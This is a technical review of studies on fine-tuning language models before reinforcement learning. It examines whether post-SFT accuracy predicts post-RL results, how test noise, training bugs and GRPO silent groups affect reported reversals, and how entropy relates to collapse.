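Kang and colleagues also varied the examples while keeping training to one epoch. They built SFT datasets from the shortest solutions, the longest solutions, random samples and mixtures.

The short solutions reproduced in the paper have roughly 700 to 750 tokens, while a long one has about 8,000, the maximum allowed in training and testing. One of the short examples says that the probability of snow on 1 January is 1/20 and asks for the probability of snow on the next 1 January. The solution reaches 1/20 quickly and spends most of its length rechecking the question. Another short example asks how long a train needs to cross a bridge. The long example is a competition problem about counting the subsets of three sets, so choosing short solutions probably also means choosing easier problems.

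Training Llama3-8B on the shortest examples raised accuracy faster during SFT than training on random ones, but led to significantly lower accuracy after RL. On Mistral-NeMo-12B, the dataset that gave the best score after SFT also did not give the best score after RL.

Kang and colleagues' explanation is that short solutions are closer to what the model already writes, which makes them easy to learn but not the best examples for gaining reasoning abilities before RL. The argument may work as follows. If the model already gives most of the tokens a high probability, SFT has little to change, so it can quickly teach the answer format and a few useful habits. But short solutions contain fewer cases of trying an approach, finding that it fails and switching to another. If the model rarely does this on its own after SFT, RL has few successful examples of it to reinforce.

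The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The short examples may prepare the model less well for reinforcement learning because they resemble its own writing, because their problems are easier, or because they contain less reasoning. Comparing short and long solutions to the same problems would at least rule out problem difficulty as the cause.

On Mistral-NeMo-12B, a small number of short examples lowered the post-SFT score, which recovered only as Kang and colleagues added more. The post-RL score also fell but took more examples to recover. At some dataset sizes, the model was back to its original accuracy after SFT but still scored lower after RL than the same model trained with RL alone.

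SFT examples can also lower the SFT score and raise the final one after RL. Kang and colleagues cite an experiment by Cen and colleagues (2025) in which examples written specifically to show exploratory behaviour had this effect.

### Qwen3-4B: large SFT gains that RL didn't keep

On Qwen3-4B-Base, the post-SFT score barely predicted the final result. When Kang and colleagues added SFT examples, accuracy after SFT rose substantially, but accuracy after RL stayed about the same. When they repeated the same data for more epochs, accuracy after RL fell, even though all the SFT models had scored far above the original model before RL.

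This is stronger evidence of harm than a reversal between two SFT models, because the comparison includes a model with no SFT. Skipping SFT would have saved compute and given a better final score. Gan and colleagues similarly found that plain SFT followed by GRPO did worse than GRPO alone on a smaller Qwen model.

Training Qwen3-4B on the longest SFT examples improved its final score, as did training on a mixture of the 10,000 longest and 10,000 shortest. These runs produced the best final Qwen3 models in the study. The other datasets in the same comparison, including the shortest examples alone, significantly lowered the final score. The mixture's success suggests that short examples aren't harmful in themselves. A dataset of only short examples may instead lack something that the long ones provide.

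The size of the harm is uncertain, though. In a separate comparison, Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on increasing numbers of the shortest examples, and the final score stayed flat rather than falling. They also describe their Qwen3 models' final scores as considerably close, so they treat the Qwen3 results as qualitative examples and leave them out of their main statistical analysis. The results are good evidence that a large SFT gain can fail to raise the final score after RL, but weaker evidence for the exact order of the datasets.

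### How closely the two scores agree

Kang and colleagues say that a model's scores before and after RL correlate. On Mistral-NeMo-12B, for example, adding more SFT examples raised both. But they also say that optimising the score before RL might not optimise the final one.

For Llama3-8B, they fitted a straight line that predicts the post-RL score from the post-SFT score. The fit had an R² of 0.43, where

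R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors from the line) / (sum of squared errors from the average)

R² would be 1 if the line predicted every final score exactly, and 0 if it did no better than predicting the average final score for every model. At 0.43, the post-SFT score accounts for 43% of the variance in final scores. This is a correlation of about 0.66, but using the post-SFT score reduces the typical prediction error by only about 25% compared with predicting the average.

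The rank correlations are a little higher. They were 0.75 for Llama3-8B and 0.78 for Mistral-NeMo-12B when Kang and colleagues varied the number of examples and epochs, and 0.69 and 0.70 when they varied which examples to use. The corresponding correlations for the loss functions that Zhang and colleagues tested on logic puzzles were only 0.20 and 0.52.

So the post-SFT score may be more useful for choosing data and training length than for choosing loss functions, although the models and tasks also differed. The post-SFT and final scores probably agree partly because some comparisons are easy. A model that learned from far more examples than another may well score higher after both SFT and reinforcement learning. The post-SFT score is likely to be less useful for choosing among a few strong candidates, which is the choice developers usually face.

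*Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly recommends judging a checkpoint by its potential for further training "rather than its immediate accuracy alone". Kang and colleagues propose held-out loss and pass@k at a large k as better predictors of the final result.

### A tool-using model that scored higher and then collapsed

In the experiments above, too much SFT reduced the improvement from RL. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, found a case where RL failed entirely. They wanted a strong reasoning model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, to run Python code while working on mathematics problems. When they simply gave the model access to Python, it almost never used it, and its accuracy on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, fell from 66% to 58%.

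They therefore fine-tuned it on solutions from GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that often runs short pieces of code as it reasons. They describe three stages of learning:

1. **Form.** The model quickly learns to call the tool often, but not how to use it well. It repeats checks or gets stuck in loops, more of its responses hit the length limit, and accuracy drops.
2. **Substance.** The number of calls levels off and the results become more useful to the reasoning. Both pass@1 and pass@8 rise.
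3. **Noise.** The model has learned most of what is useful and starts to copy incidental features of the teacher's solutions, such as their length. Accuracy levels off or declines.

Cheng and colleagues started RL from one checkpoint in each stage, after 1, 8 and 16 epochs. They used Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which is similar to GRPO but compares the probabilities of whole answers under the new and old weights rather than those of individual tokens. The runs from epochs 1 and 16 eventually collapsed. Before RL, the epoch 16 checkpoint had a higher pass@1 than the epoch 8 checkpoint, so choosing the checkpoint with the highest pass@1 would have led to a run that collapsed.

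Cheng and colleagues explain the two failures differently. At epoch 1, the model already called the tool often but had no effective strategy for using it. The reward depended only on the final answer, and they argue that RL amplified the model's bad habits along with its other habits. A low score after SFT therefore doesn't mean that the model has more room to improve.

The training–inference mismatch was about five times as large at epoch 16 as at epoch 8. RL systems commonly use one program to generate rollouts quickly and another to calculate the weight updates. Both use the same model, but small numerical differences can make them assign different probabilities to the same token. This matters because the update depends on ratios of probabilities. If the generating program gives a token a probability of 0.002 and the training program gives it 0.001, the probabilities differ by only 0.001,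 but the ratio is off by a factor of two.

Cheng and colleagues think that overfitting to the teacher caused the larger mismatch. They add that the tool's replies, which the model didn't write, make the model more likely to produce tokens with extremely low probabilities, and that this makes RL harder to optimise. But they didn't vary the mismatch while keeping the SFT checkpoint fixed, so it could be the cause of the collapse or another symptom of too much SFT.

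The RL settings also mattered. In a separate comparison, RL collapsed when Cheng and colleagues made four updates from each batch of rollouts, but was stable when they made one. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its internal networks. RL became more stable still when the training program used the same networks as the generating program for each token. A checkpoint that fails under one RL setup might therefore work under another.

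The right amount of SFT also varied between models. Cheng and colleagues settled on 8 epochs for the 30-billion-parameter model and 12 for a 4-billion-parameter model. They started RL after 4 epochs on GLM-4.7-Flash, which could already use tools. Kang and colleagues saw no further benefit after 2 epochs on Mistral-NeMo-12B, so neither study supports a general rule for the number of epochs.

Cheng and colleagues' results also complicate the case for long examples. Removing solutions of more than 16,000 tokens from the SFT data raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 78.3% to 82.5% on problems from the 2025 HMMT, a student mathematics competition, and left it almost unchanged on BeyondAIME. Kang and colleagues' longest examples were only about half as long as that cutoff. Very short solutions may leave out useful reasoning, while very long ones may teach the model to ramble. However,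 Cheng and colleagues compared the models only after SFT, so the effect on the score after reinforcement learning is unknown.

### A practitioner's choice of checkpoint

In *SignalReasoner*, a much smaller project, Sun (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base on 3,542 worked solutions, some about wireless communications and some about general mathematics, and then ran RL on graduate-level signal-processing problems. Starting RL from the last SFT checkpoint gave "noticeably worse" accuracy than starting from an earlier one, so Sun used an intermediate checkpoint for every experiment that combined SFT and RL.

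Sun suggests that the last checkpoint had become too concentrated on the format and answer patterns of the SFT data, leaving RL too little variety to work with. The report supports the advice to try an earlier checkpoint, but it gives no scores for the comparison, before or after RL, so it doesn't show that the last checkpoint had scored higher after SFT.

Sun lists only one epoch of SFT, or about 98 updates at the stated batch size. If that is correct, a model can pass its best starting point for RL without seeing any example twice. But the loss curves make the single epoch uncertain. The held-out loss fell to about 0.684 and then rose to about 0.71, while the training loss fell to about 0.36. In a first epoch, every training batch is new to the model, so the two losses should be similar if the examples come from the same mixture. Either the held-out examples were harder to predict or the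 run repeated examples more than the settings indicate.

Sun also compared RL with and without SFT, using GRPO, GSPO and Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization (GMPO), a GRPO variant that reduces the influence of tokens with extreme probability ratios. These are the percentage accuracies on the 800 test problems.

| RL algorithm | Without SFT | With SFT | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 12.37 | 28.75 | +16.38 |
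| GRPO | 34.50 | 34.38 | −0.12 |
| GSPO | 34.88 | 37.75 | +2.87 |
| GMPO | 34.63 | 39.12 | +4.49 |

SFT gave the model a lead of more than 16 points. The model lost all of that lead with GRPO but kept a small part of it with GSPO and GMPO. The choice of RL algorithm may affect how much of an SFT gain remains after RL, although with 800 problems a difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

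## How much of a reported reversal could be chance or an unequal comparison?

Every score in these studies comes from a limited set of test questions, and often from a single RL run, so two models can swap ranks by chance. Chance could explain most of the swaps in Zhang and colleagues' puzzle tables. It is less likely to explain the largest changes in those tables, or a few reversals elsewhere that were measured with larger tests or repeated runs.

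### The margin of error on 80 puzzles

Zhang and colleagues don't state how many puzzles they tested on, but nearly all their pass@1 and pass@8 scores are multiples of 1.25%, or 1/80. That suggests they used 80 puzzles, with one attempt at each for pass@1, since averaging over several attempts would produce more finely spaced scores. Of the four exceptions, 58.76% and 68.80% look like 58.75% and 68.75% with a rounding or typing error, but 42.75% and 36.40% don't correspond to any whole number of puzzles out of 80.

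If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n questions, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

When a model solves 20% of 80 puzzles, the standard error of its accuracy is 4.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such models is 6.3 points, because the two errors combine. To meet the usual 95% standard, a difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, which is about 12 points at this accuracy and closer to 15 near 50% accuracy.

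A reversal involves two differences, one before RL and one after, and both need to be larger than their margins of error. These are the most striking cases among the existing objectives, in percentage points. A negative lead means that the objective named first had fallen behind.

| Model and comparison | Lead before RL | Margin | Lead after RL | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B: TopLogP over KL, β = 0.3 | +15.00 | 10.0 | −12.50 | 11.3 |
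| 1.7B: TopLogP over (1−p^α)/α | +11.25 | 10.7 | −11.25 | 11.1 |
| 1.7B: TopLogP over KL, β = 0.03 | +10.00 | 11.0 | −32.75 | 12.7 |
| 1.7B: plain SFT over KL, β = 0.03 | +12.50 | 11.3 | −12.75 | 14.8 |
| 4B: BottomP over plain SFT | +22.50 | 12.2 | −3.75 | 15.2 |
| 4B: TopP over TopLogP | +3.75 | 14.8 | −16.26 | 15.3 |

Across both models, 23 of the 66 pairs of objectives change order. Only the first two pairs in the table pass at both stages, and the second barely does. With so many pairs to search, one or two narrow passes are weak evidence.

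The evidence that RL changed the gaps is stronger. The gap between TopLogP and light KL regularisation changed by 42.75 points, against a margin of 17. The gap between BottomP and plain SFT on the larger model changed by 26.25 points, against a margin of 19. BottomP almost certainly lost much of its lead, but it is unclear whether it ended up behind.

These margins are probably too wide, because they treat the two models' results as independent when both models attempted the same puzzles. Suppose one model solves 16 of the 80 puzzles, and the other solves eight of those 16 and no others. The models then disagree on only eight puzzles, and the margin for the 10-point difference falls from 11 points to 6.6. Comparing results puzzle by puzzle might therefore confirm more of the reversals. However, none of these margins accounts for chance variation between training runs.

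### Reversals on larger tests

A test with more questions can detect smaller reversals. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for either 2 or 32 epochs, then ran the same RL on both versions. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions, the 32-epoch model led by 31.7% to 28.1% before RL and trailed by 45.2% to 51.6% after it. The margins of error for these gaps are about 3.5 points before RL and 3.8 after, so the 3.6-point lead barely exceeds its margin, while the 6.4-point deficit clearly exceeds its own.

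The MATH-500 reversal that Kang and colleagues report, from a 5-point deficit to a 5.94-point lead, is less certain. With 500 questions, the margin of error on the difference between two independent scores can be as large as 6.2 points. Comparing the models question by question would probably narrow that margin enough to show whether the reversal is due to chance. More attempts at each question would help less, because they reduce the chance variation in the model's answers but not in which questions the test includes.

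### How noise weakens a rank correlation

Even if RL kept the true order perfectly, noisy scores would scramble some of the ranks. The usual correction relies on reliability, which is the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from real differences between the models. If the errors before and after RL are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability before × reliability after)

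If the true correlation between post-SFT and post-RL scores were 0.9 and each score had a reliability of 0.7, the observed correlation would be about 0.63. Measurement error would account for the whole drop, but a reader might conclude that the post-SFT score is a mediocre predictor.

Subtracting the expected test noise from the observed variation in Zhang and colleagues' tables gives an estimate of the scores' reliability, which is the share of their variation that is not test noise. Reliability is about 0.71 before RL and 0.84 after it on the smaller model, and 0.86 and 0.71 on the larger one. On either model, this much noise would lower a true correlation of 0.9 to about 0.7. Correcting for it raises the observed rank correlation from 0.20 to about 0.26 on the smaller model and from 0.52 to about 0.66 on the larger one, though the formula is only approximate for rank correlations. Test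 noise therefore explains a small part of the disagreement on the smaller model and could explain much of it on the larger one. But with only ten and seven objectives, the correlations themselves are very uncertain.

Noise is a much weaker explanation for Kang and colleagues' results. Their rank correlations between post-SFT and post-RL scores, 0.69 to 0.78, come from only 10 to 17 SFT models each, but each score averages far more answers than a score in the puzzle tables. Pass@64, also measured before RL, had rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.98 with the same final scores. Those correlations would be impossible if the final scores were mostly noise. By the formula above, the reliability of the final scores must be at least the square of the correlation, or roughly 0.85 to 0.96. So there seem to be real differences between these models that the post-SFT score doesn't capture.

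Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) report the opposite case in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2-1B, on 361 versions of the GSM8K training solutions. One version was correct. In the others, they planted errors, such as a wrong operator or a missing step, in 10% to 100% of the solutions. They then ran GRPO on every model and measured pass@2.

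Before RL, the worst model scored 43.57 points below the one trained on correct solutions. After RL, the largest shortfall was 1.83 points, which is about one standard error for a difference between two scores near 60% on 1,319 questions. The correlation between accuracy before and after RL was close to zero at every k from 1 to 32. Misra and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning after SFT isn't necessary for successful RL, and that seems right in this setting. But the near-zero correlation adds little support, because once RL has made the final scores nearly equal, most of the remaining variation is noise that no earlier score could predict. This rank compression isn't evidence that RL reorders models.

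### Why the top SFT score tends to fall back

When a developer picks the SFT model with the best score out of many, that score tends to be inflated by luck. Suppose twenty SFT models all have a true accuracy of 20%, and each is tested on 80 puzzles. On average, the best of the twenty will score about 28%. If RL then improves all of them equally, the former leader should score about the same as the others on a new test. RL will seem to have erased an 8-point lead, when the lead was only due to chance.

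A model's true lead over the average is probably smaller than its observed lead, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. When the models differ in ability, the best guess of the true lead is the observed lead times the test's reliability. A model that scores 10 points above average on a test with a reliability of 0.7 is probably about 7 points better than average.

Regression to the mean can shrink or erase a lead, but it doesn't explain why the leader would finish below average. It is therefore a good explanation for many small swaps in rank, but a poor one for DFT's fall from first place to last in Chen, Liu and Meng's experiments. Chance is even less likely because DFT also fell behind plain SFT in Wang, Salzmann and colleagues' independent test on another model.

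### One RL run, or the best of several

Even a test with thousands of questions doesn't show how much scores would vary if training were repeated. RL samples its own training data, so the same starting model can end up with different scores when the random seed changes. Misra and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on just eight three-line addition examples. After RL, the model scored 60.93% if the sums had been correct and 69.30% if they had been wrong. It would be strange if training on wrong sums raised the score by 8 points, so ordinary variation between runs may explain the difference. They report no repeated runs that could test this.

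Only a few studies repeated the RL stage. Aphale and Liu (2026) did so in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a coding model they fine-tuned for 1 to 5.8 epochs before GRPO.

| Study | RL runs per SFT model | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | No repeats reported | One score per objective, apparently on 80 puzzles |
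| Kang and colleagues | At least four | Best result across runs and checkpoints |
| Aphale and Liu | Three | Average of the runs at their best step, on 40 problems |
| Liu and colleagues | No repeats reported; same seed for every model | One score per benchmark |
| Misra and colleagues | No repeats reported | One score per SFT dataset, on 1,319 questions |

Using the same seed for every model, as Liu and colleagues did, doesn't remove chance from the comparison. Two different models generate different answers from the same random numbers, so their runs soon have little in common.

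Repeating the runs helps only if the reported score represents a typical run. Suppose recipe A averages 50% after RL with a standard deviation of 1 point, and recipe B averages 49% with a standard deviation of 3. The best of four runs will average about 51.0% for A and 52.1% for B, so the worse recipe will usually look better. Kang and colleagues also evaluated at least four checkpoints across each RL run, which gives an erratic recipe even more chances at a high score. Reporting the best run is sensible if developers can train several models and keep one, but the average is a better guide for a developer who can train only one.

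Aphale and Liu found a reversal in all three of their runs. Before RL, average pass@1 was 15.1% for the model with one epoch of SFT and 18.7% for the model with 5.8. During RL, their best average pass@10 scores were 80.6% and 48.1%, respectively. The two models' scores in individual runs didn't overlap at either stage, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Taking the best step probably didn't create the gap either. In the run they describe from start to finish, the 5.8-epoch model peaked at the first evaluation and then got much worse, so reporting its peak makes it look better than a later score would.

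But a second evaluation in the same study found a much smaller gap. With 128 answers per problem instead of 20, average pass@10 after RL was 59.7% for the one-epoch model and 55.3% for the 5.8-epoch model. The 1.9-epoch model scored highest, at 64.3%. Sampling more answers makes an estimate of pass@10 more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it, so the two evaluations must differ in some other way. The 5.8-epoch model still went from the highest pass@10 before RL to the lowest after it. Its deficit could be anywhere from 4 points to more than 30, and 4 points is a small difference on a set of 40 problems.

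### Faulty and poorly tuned SFT

A comparison can also mislead because one of the models was trained badly. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found two bugs in widely used training software that had lowered plain SFT's scores in several published comparisons.

The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. To save memory, developers often split a batch into smaller pieces, add up the gradients and then update the weights once. When they also kept the optimiser's data in ordinary computer memory rather than on the GPU, only the gradients from the first piece reached the optimiser. Most of each batch therefore had effectively no influence on training, and no error message appeared.

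The other bug was that the software averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged the results, which gave every piece the same weight regardless of length. If one piece has 100 response tokens and another has 900, each token in the short piece counts nine times as much as a token in the long one.

Limozin and colleagues measured the effect of the two bugs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with three SFT runs per setting. With both bugs, the model averaged 48.3% over six benchmarks. Fixing only the loss raised the average to 49.1%, fixing only the optimiser to 53.4%, and fixing both to 54.0%. A model trained with an independent implementation in other software scored 53.8%, which is good evidence that the fixes were correct.

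A 5.7-point error is larger than many of the differences between SFT objectives. Several groups had reported that mixed-policy methods, which blend SFT and RL into one stage, beat SFT followed by RL. But once the error was corrected, the two-stage pipeline averaged 57.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, 3.8 points above the best mixed-policy result. On Llama-3.1-8B it led by 22.2 points, although some of the competing scores for that model came from papers that used a different prompt format.

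Poor settings did about as much harm as the bugs. When Limozin and colleagues copied the SFT settings from one of the mixed-policy papers, including a learning rate ten times lower than their own, the model averaged 48.3%. With their own settings it averaged 53.8%. Loss functions that weight tokens differently may well need different learning rates, so a fair comparison would tune the rate for each. Zhang and colleagues tried several strengths of KL penalty but otherwise ran the existing objectives at settings recommended in earlier work. For their own method, PEAR, they tested how many neighbouring tokens should share a weight, and accuracy on the smaller model ranged from 45% to 68.75% depending on the number chosen. This uneven tuning is more of a problem for the claim that PEAR beats its rivals than for the finding that the rivals change order after reinforcement learning.

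The bugs could also affect the evidence on reversals. Kang and colleagues used LLaMA-Factory for SFT, as did Liu and colleagues for their mathematics models. Limozin and colleagues list LLaMA-Factory as affected by both bugs, though the optimiser bug affects it only in the memory-saving setup. A bug that affects every model in a study equally is unlikely to reverse their order. But the loss bug gives extra weight to tokens in short examples, and Kang and colleagues compared short examples, long examples and mixtures of the two, so the bug may have changed what models learned from the mixtures.

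### Unequal conditions during RL and testing

Every SFT model should also get the same amount of RL, and that amount can affect the result. In the run that Aphale and Liu describe in detail, the one-epoch model led the 5.8-epoch model by 22 points after 50 steps and by about 45 after 400. Stopping at 50 steps would have shown the same winner but about half the gap. If one model learns slowly but finishes higher, stopping early could even make the worse model look better.

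RL settings that suit one model can put the others at a disadvantage. Aphale and Liu chose their RL problems by testing the 2.9-epoch model and keeping the problems it solved in 1 to 14 of 16 attempts. The same problems might be too easy or too hard for the other models. This selection should have favoured the 2.9-epoch model, but that model came third of five by peak score, so the selection probably doesn't explain the ranking.

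Sampling temperature can also change which model scores higher. A lower temperature makes a model choose its most likely tokens more often, which helps a model that usually gives the right step the highest probability but often samples a wrong one. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and at each one a model gives the right step a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. At a temperature of 1.0, it gets all 20 right 12% of the time. At 0.6, the probability of each right step rises to 0.975 and the success rate to 60%. A very confident model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at either temperature, so lowering the temperature reverses the models' ranking without any training. Kang and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 for both RL and testing, while Liu and colleagues used 1.0 for RL and 0.6 for testing. Either choice is defensible, but scores before and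 after RL are comparable only if both tests use the same temperature.

Contamination is harder to rule out. If a model's pretraining data included the test questions, its score partly measures memory, and a higher score after RL may reflect only better recall of the answers. Kang and colleagues warn that many findings rely on contaminated models, citing *Reasoning or Memorization?* by Wu and colleagues (2025), which attributes unreliable RL results to contamination. Newly generated puzzles largely avoid this problem. Liu and colleagues chose EvoLM-4B because its pretraining data excluded the test sets. Aphale and Liu removed training problems that resembled the test problems, about a fifth of their SFT pool, but this doesn't remove any contamination from the original model's pretraining.

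## How can a confident SFT model run out of learning signal under GRPO?

Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem when all its sampled answers earn the same reward. SFT could make a model so confident that this happens often, and the model would then score well before RL but stop improving during it. Aphale and Liu (ICML 2026 workshop) use this idea to explain why their longest-trained coding model did worst after RL.

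The arithmetic behind the explanation is sound, but the explanation only partly fits their results. The model got much worse, whereas a lack of signal alone can only stop it from improving.

### How often a group gives no signal

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p, and GRPO samples g independent answers with rewards of 0 or 1. If a fraction m of the answers is correct, the variance of the rewards within the group is m − m². Over many groups, m averages p, and m² averages p² + p(1−p)/g because m varies around p from group to group. The expected variance is therefore

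p − p² − p(1−p)/g = p(1−p)(g−1)/g

It is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

A group gives no signal at all if every answer is wrong, which has probability (1−p)^g, or if every answer is right, which has probability p^g. The chance of such a silent group is

(1−p)^g + p^g

For groups of eight, the two formulas give these values.

| Success probability p | Expected variance | Silent groups |
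|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.017 | 85% |
| 0.083 | 0.067 | 50% |
| 0.187 | 0.133 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.8% |
| 0.917 | 0.067 | 50% |
| 0.98 | 0.017 | 85% |

Half the groups give no learning signal when the second formula equals 0.5. At low p the term p^8 is negligible, so (1−p)^8 = 0.5 and p = 1 − 0.5^(1/8), or 0.083. This threshold falls to 0.042 for groups of 16 and 0.021 for groups of 32. Doubling the group size roughly halves the accuracy a model needs, but it also doubles the number of answers to generate.

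The silent share is a better guide to the learning signal in standard GRPO than the expected variance. Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which gives a group with one correct answer the same average squared advantage as a group with four. The signal therefore depends mostly on how many groups have any variance. Aphale and Liu leave this division out of their derivation, but that may matter little in practice, since *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports similar performance with and without it.

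Groups with no learning signal also weaken the update when the training program counts them in the batch average. In the same scaling study, leaving them out raised the accuracy at which RL levelled off. DAPO also replaces them by sampling more problems until it has a full batch of groups that provide a signal.

Neither method teaches the model to solve the problems it always fails. *POPE* (2026) reports that rewarding higher entropy, or training for pass@k instead of pass@1, didn't solve this either. Its own method did better by giving the model the opening of a correct solution to continue, and what the model learned carried over to problems presented without an opening.

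### Why confidence matters as well as accuracy

Both formulas apply to a single problem, and p varies between problems. At an average accuracy of 0.187, if the model has the same chance of success on every problem, 19% of groups of eight give no learning signal, but if it always solves some problems and never solves the rest, none of the groups give any. Confidence can therefore remove the learning signal without changing the accuracy, by pushing the success probability on each problem towards 0 or 1.

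Aphale and Liu put an average accuracy into the formula, which gives the lowest silent share consistent with that average. They take the accuracy from HumanEval+, a coding benchmark, while GRPO sampled its groups from a separate set of training problems. They therefore calculated their silent shares from test scores rather than counting the silent groups in training.

Before GRPO was introduced, *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou et al., 2023) proved that the expected gradient for an input approaches zero as the standard deviation of its rewards does, even if the average reward is far from the best possible. In the paper's experiments, though, SFT solved this problem. Small pretrained models gave uniformly poor answers to many inputs, and a short period of SFT made the rewards vary. A higher learning rate, a different temperature or an entropy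 bonus didn't solve the problem. On some datasets, SFT on 1% of the inputs let RL reach 96% of the reward it reached after SFT on all of them.

SFT can therefore add learning signal by helping a model succeed some of the time, or remove it by making the model succeed or fail every time. Razin and colleagues thought near-deterministic outputs were unlikely to be a problem for language models, "barring extreme cases". Aphale and Liu think long SFT can produce such a case.

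### Longer SFT on two coding models

Aphale and Liu ran their experiment on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B as well as Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. The SFT data were 5,000 coding problems with solutions from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then trained each checkpoint with GRPO for 400 steps, using groups of eight and no KL penalty. The table shows averages over three seeds, with entropy in nats (natural-log units).

| Model | SFT epochs | Entropy before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL |
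|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 |
| Qwen | 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 |
| Qwen | 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 |
| Qwen | 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 |
| Qwen | 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 |
| DeepSeek | 1.0 | 0.399 | 0.351 | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek | 1.9 | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.891 |
| DeepSeek | 3.8 | 0.285 | 0.413 | 0.881 |
| DeepSeek | 5.8 | 0.185 | 0.413 | 0.888 |

On the Qwen model, the reversal came with a nearly 50% drop in entropy. On the DeepSeek model, the final results were close, with the highest and lowest peaks only 0.03 apart.

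Aphale and Liu explain the Qwen result as a cycle. Long SFT narrows the model's output, so the eight answers in a group become nearly identical and earn the same reward. GRPO then has no signal to correct the model with, and accuracy falls further. In the run they describe in detail, the 5.8-epoch model's pass@1 fell from 0.085 at step 50 to 0.020 at step 200. By their formula, the share of groups with no signal rose from about 49% to 85%.

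They argue that the DeepSeek models avoided this cycle because their accuracy was at least four times the 0.083 threshold. At that accuracy, the formula gives a silent share of at most about 3%.

### Where the explanation falls short

The Qwen model trained for 5.8 epochs probably started RL with more learning signal than the one trained for one epoch, which is the opposite of what this account predicts. The formula gives 27% silent groups for the one-epoch model and 19% for the 5.8-epoch model, which had the higher accuracy. Pass@10, which allows for differences between problems, gives the same ordering. It was 0.663 for the one-epoch model and 0.700 for the 5.8-epoch model, so a group of ten answers would be entirely wrong 34% and 30% of the time, respectively. The ordering could only reverse if the 5.8-epoch model had many more groups with only correct answers.

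Across the 15 Qwen runs, Aphale and Liu also found a correlation of −0.75 between the expected variance before RL and the peak pass@10. Runs with more variance before RL tended to have a lower peak pass@10, the opposite of what a shortage of signal would produce.

A shortage of signal also can't explain why accuracy fell. Silent groups don't change the model, so if every group were silent, accuracy would stay where it started. The 5.8-epoch model fell from 0.187 to 0.020. Some of the early drop may reflect differences between the two evaluations, but the fall from 0.085 to 0.020 was measured within a single evaluation. The formula implies that many groups still produced updates over that period, and those updates could have lowered accuracy.

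Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover optimiser momentum and weight decay degraded the model once the signal had gone, but weight decay is far too weak to do this. If RL used the same optimiser and decay setting as SFT, 200 steps at their RL learning rate would have shrunk the weights by about 0.00002%. Momentum normally fades within a few dozen steps after the gradients stop. The state of the weights after long SFT could matter in other ways, but that is a separate explanation from silent groups.

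*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) describes a collapse whose cause is easier to separate from its consequences. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 RL steps. Over the same period, its answers grew to the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once almost every answer failed, most updates carried no signal from reward differences, and the model didn't recover. Silent groups probably explain why the collapse lasted, but the long, unfinished answers better explain how it began. Response lengths and format errors from Aphale and Liu's run would show whether something similar happened there.

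Their results also don't look like those of a model that keeps repeating itself. If it gave nearly identical answers each time it tried a problem, its pass@10 would be close to its pass@1. At step 200, its pass@10 was 0.176, almost nine times its pass@1 of 0.020. That is close to the highest pass@10 possible at that accuracy, about 0.183, which requires the same 2% chance of success on every problem. So the model's few correct answers were spread thinly over many problems rather than concentrated on a few that it always solved.

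The signal wasn't completely gone either, because a model with no gradient wouldn't have recovered. In the same run, pass@10 fell from 0.527 at step 50 to 0.176 at step 200, then partly recovered to 0.331 at step 400.

The entropy measurements are weak evidence about variety too. Aphale and Liu measured entropy only at the first token of each response, which can be low even when entropy is high later in the program. They used 40 problems before RL, and the lowest value from five problems during RL. Their broader measures of variety changed much less before RL. Between 1 and 5.8 epochs, pass@64 fell only from 0.932 to 0.897, while pass@10 rose.

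*Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) provides better evidence that long SFT can narrow a model's output. It measures entropy throughout each response. After 12 or 14 epochs of SFT, entropy fell close to zero partway through generation, and the models wrote nearly identical code skeletons. Models trained for 8 or 10 epochs kept a moderate entropy and performed best. A model trained for 4 epochs had high entropy throughout but did less well, so more entropy wasn't always better. The number of epochs also affected what the models learned, so entropy may not explain the differences in performance.

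### Did the two coding models really behave differently?

In the larger evaluation, with 128 answers per problem, RL lowered pass@10 for every Qwen checkpoint, by 0.067 for the one-epoch model, 0.017 for the 1.9-epoch model and 0.148 for the 5.8-epoch model. The one-epoch model's pass@10 fell even though its pass@1 stayed between 0.276 and 0.335 throughout the run that Aphale and Liu describe, far above the threshold. So RL can reduce pass@10 without most groups losing their learning signal.

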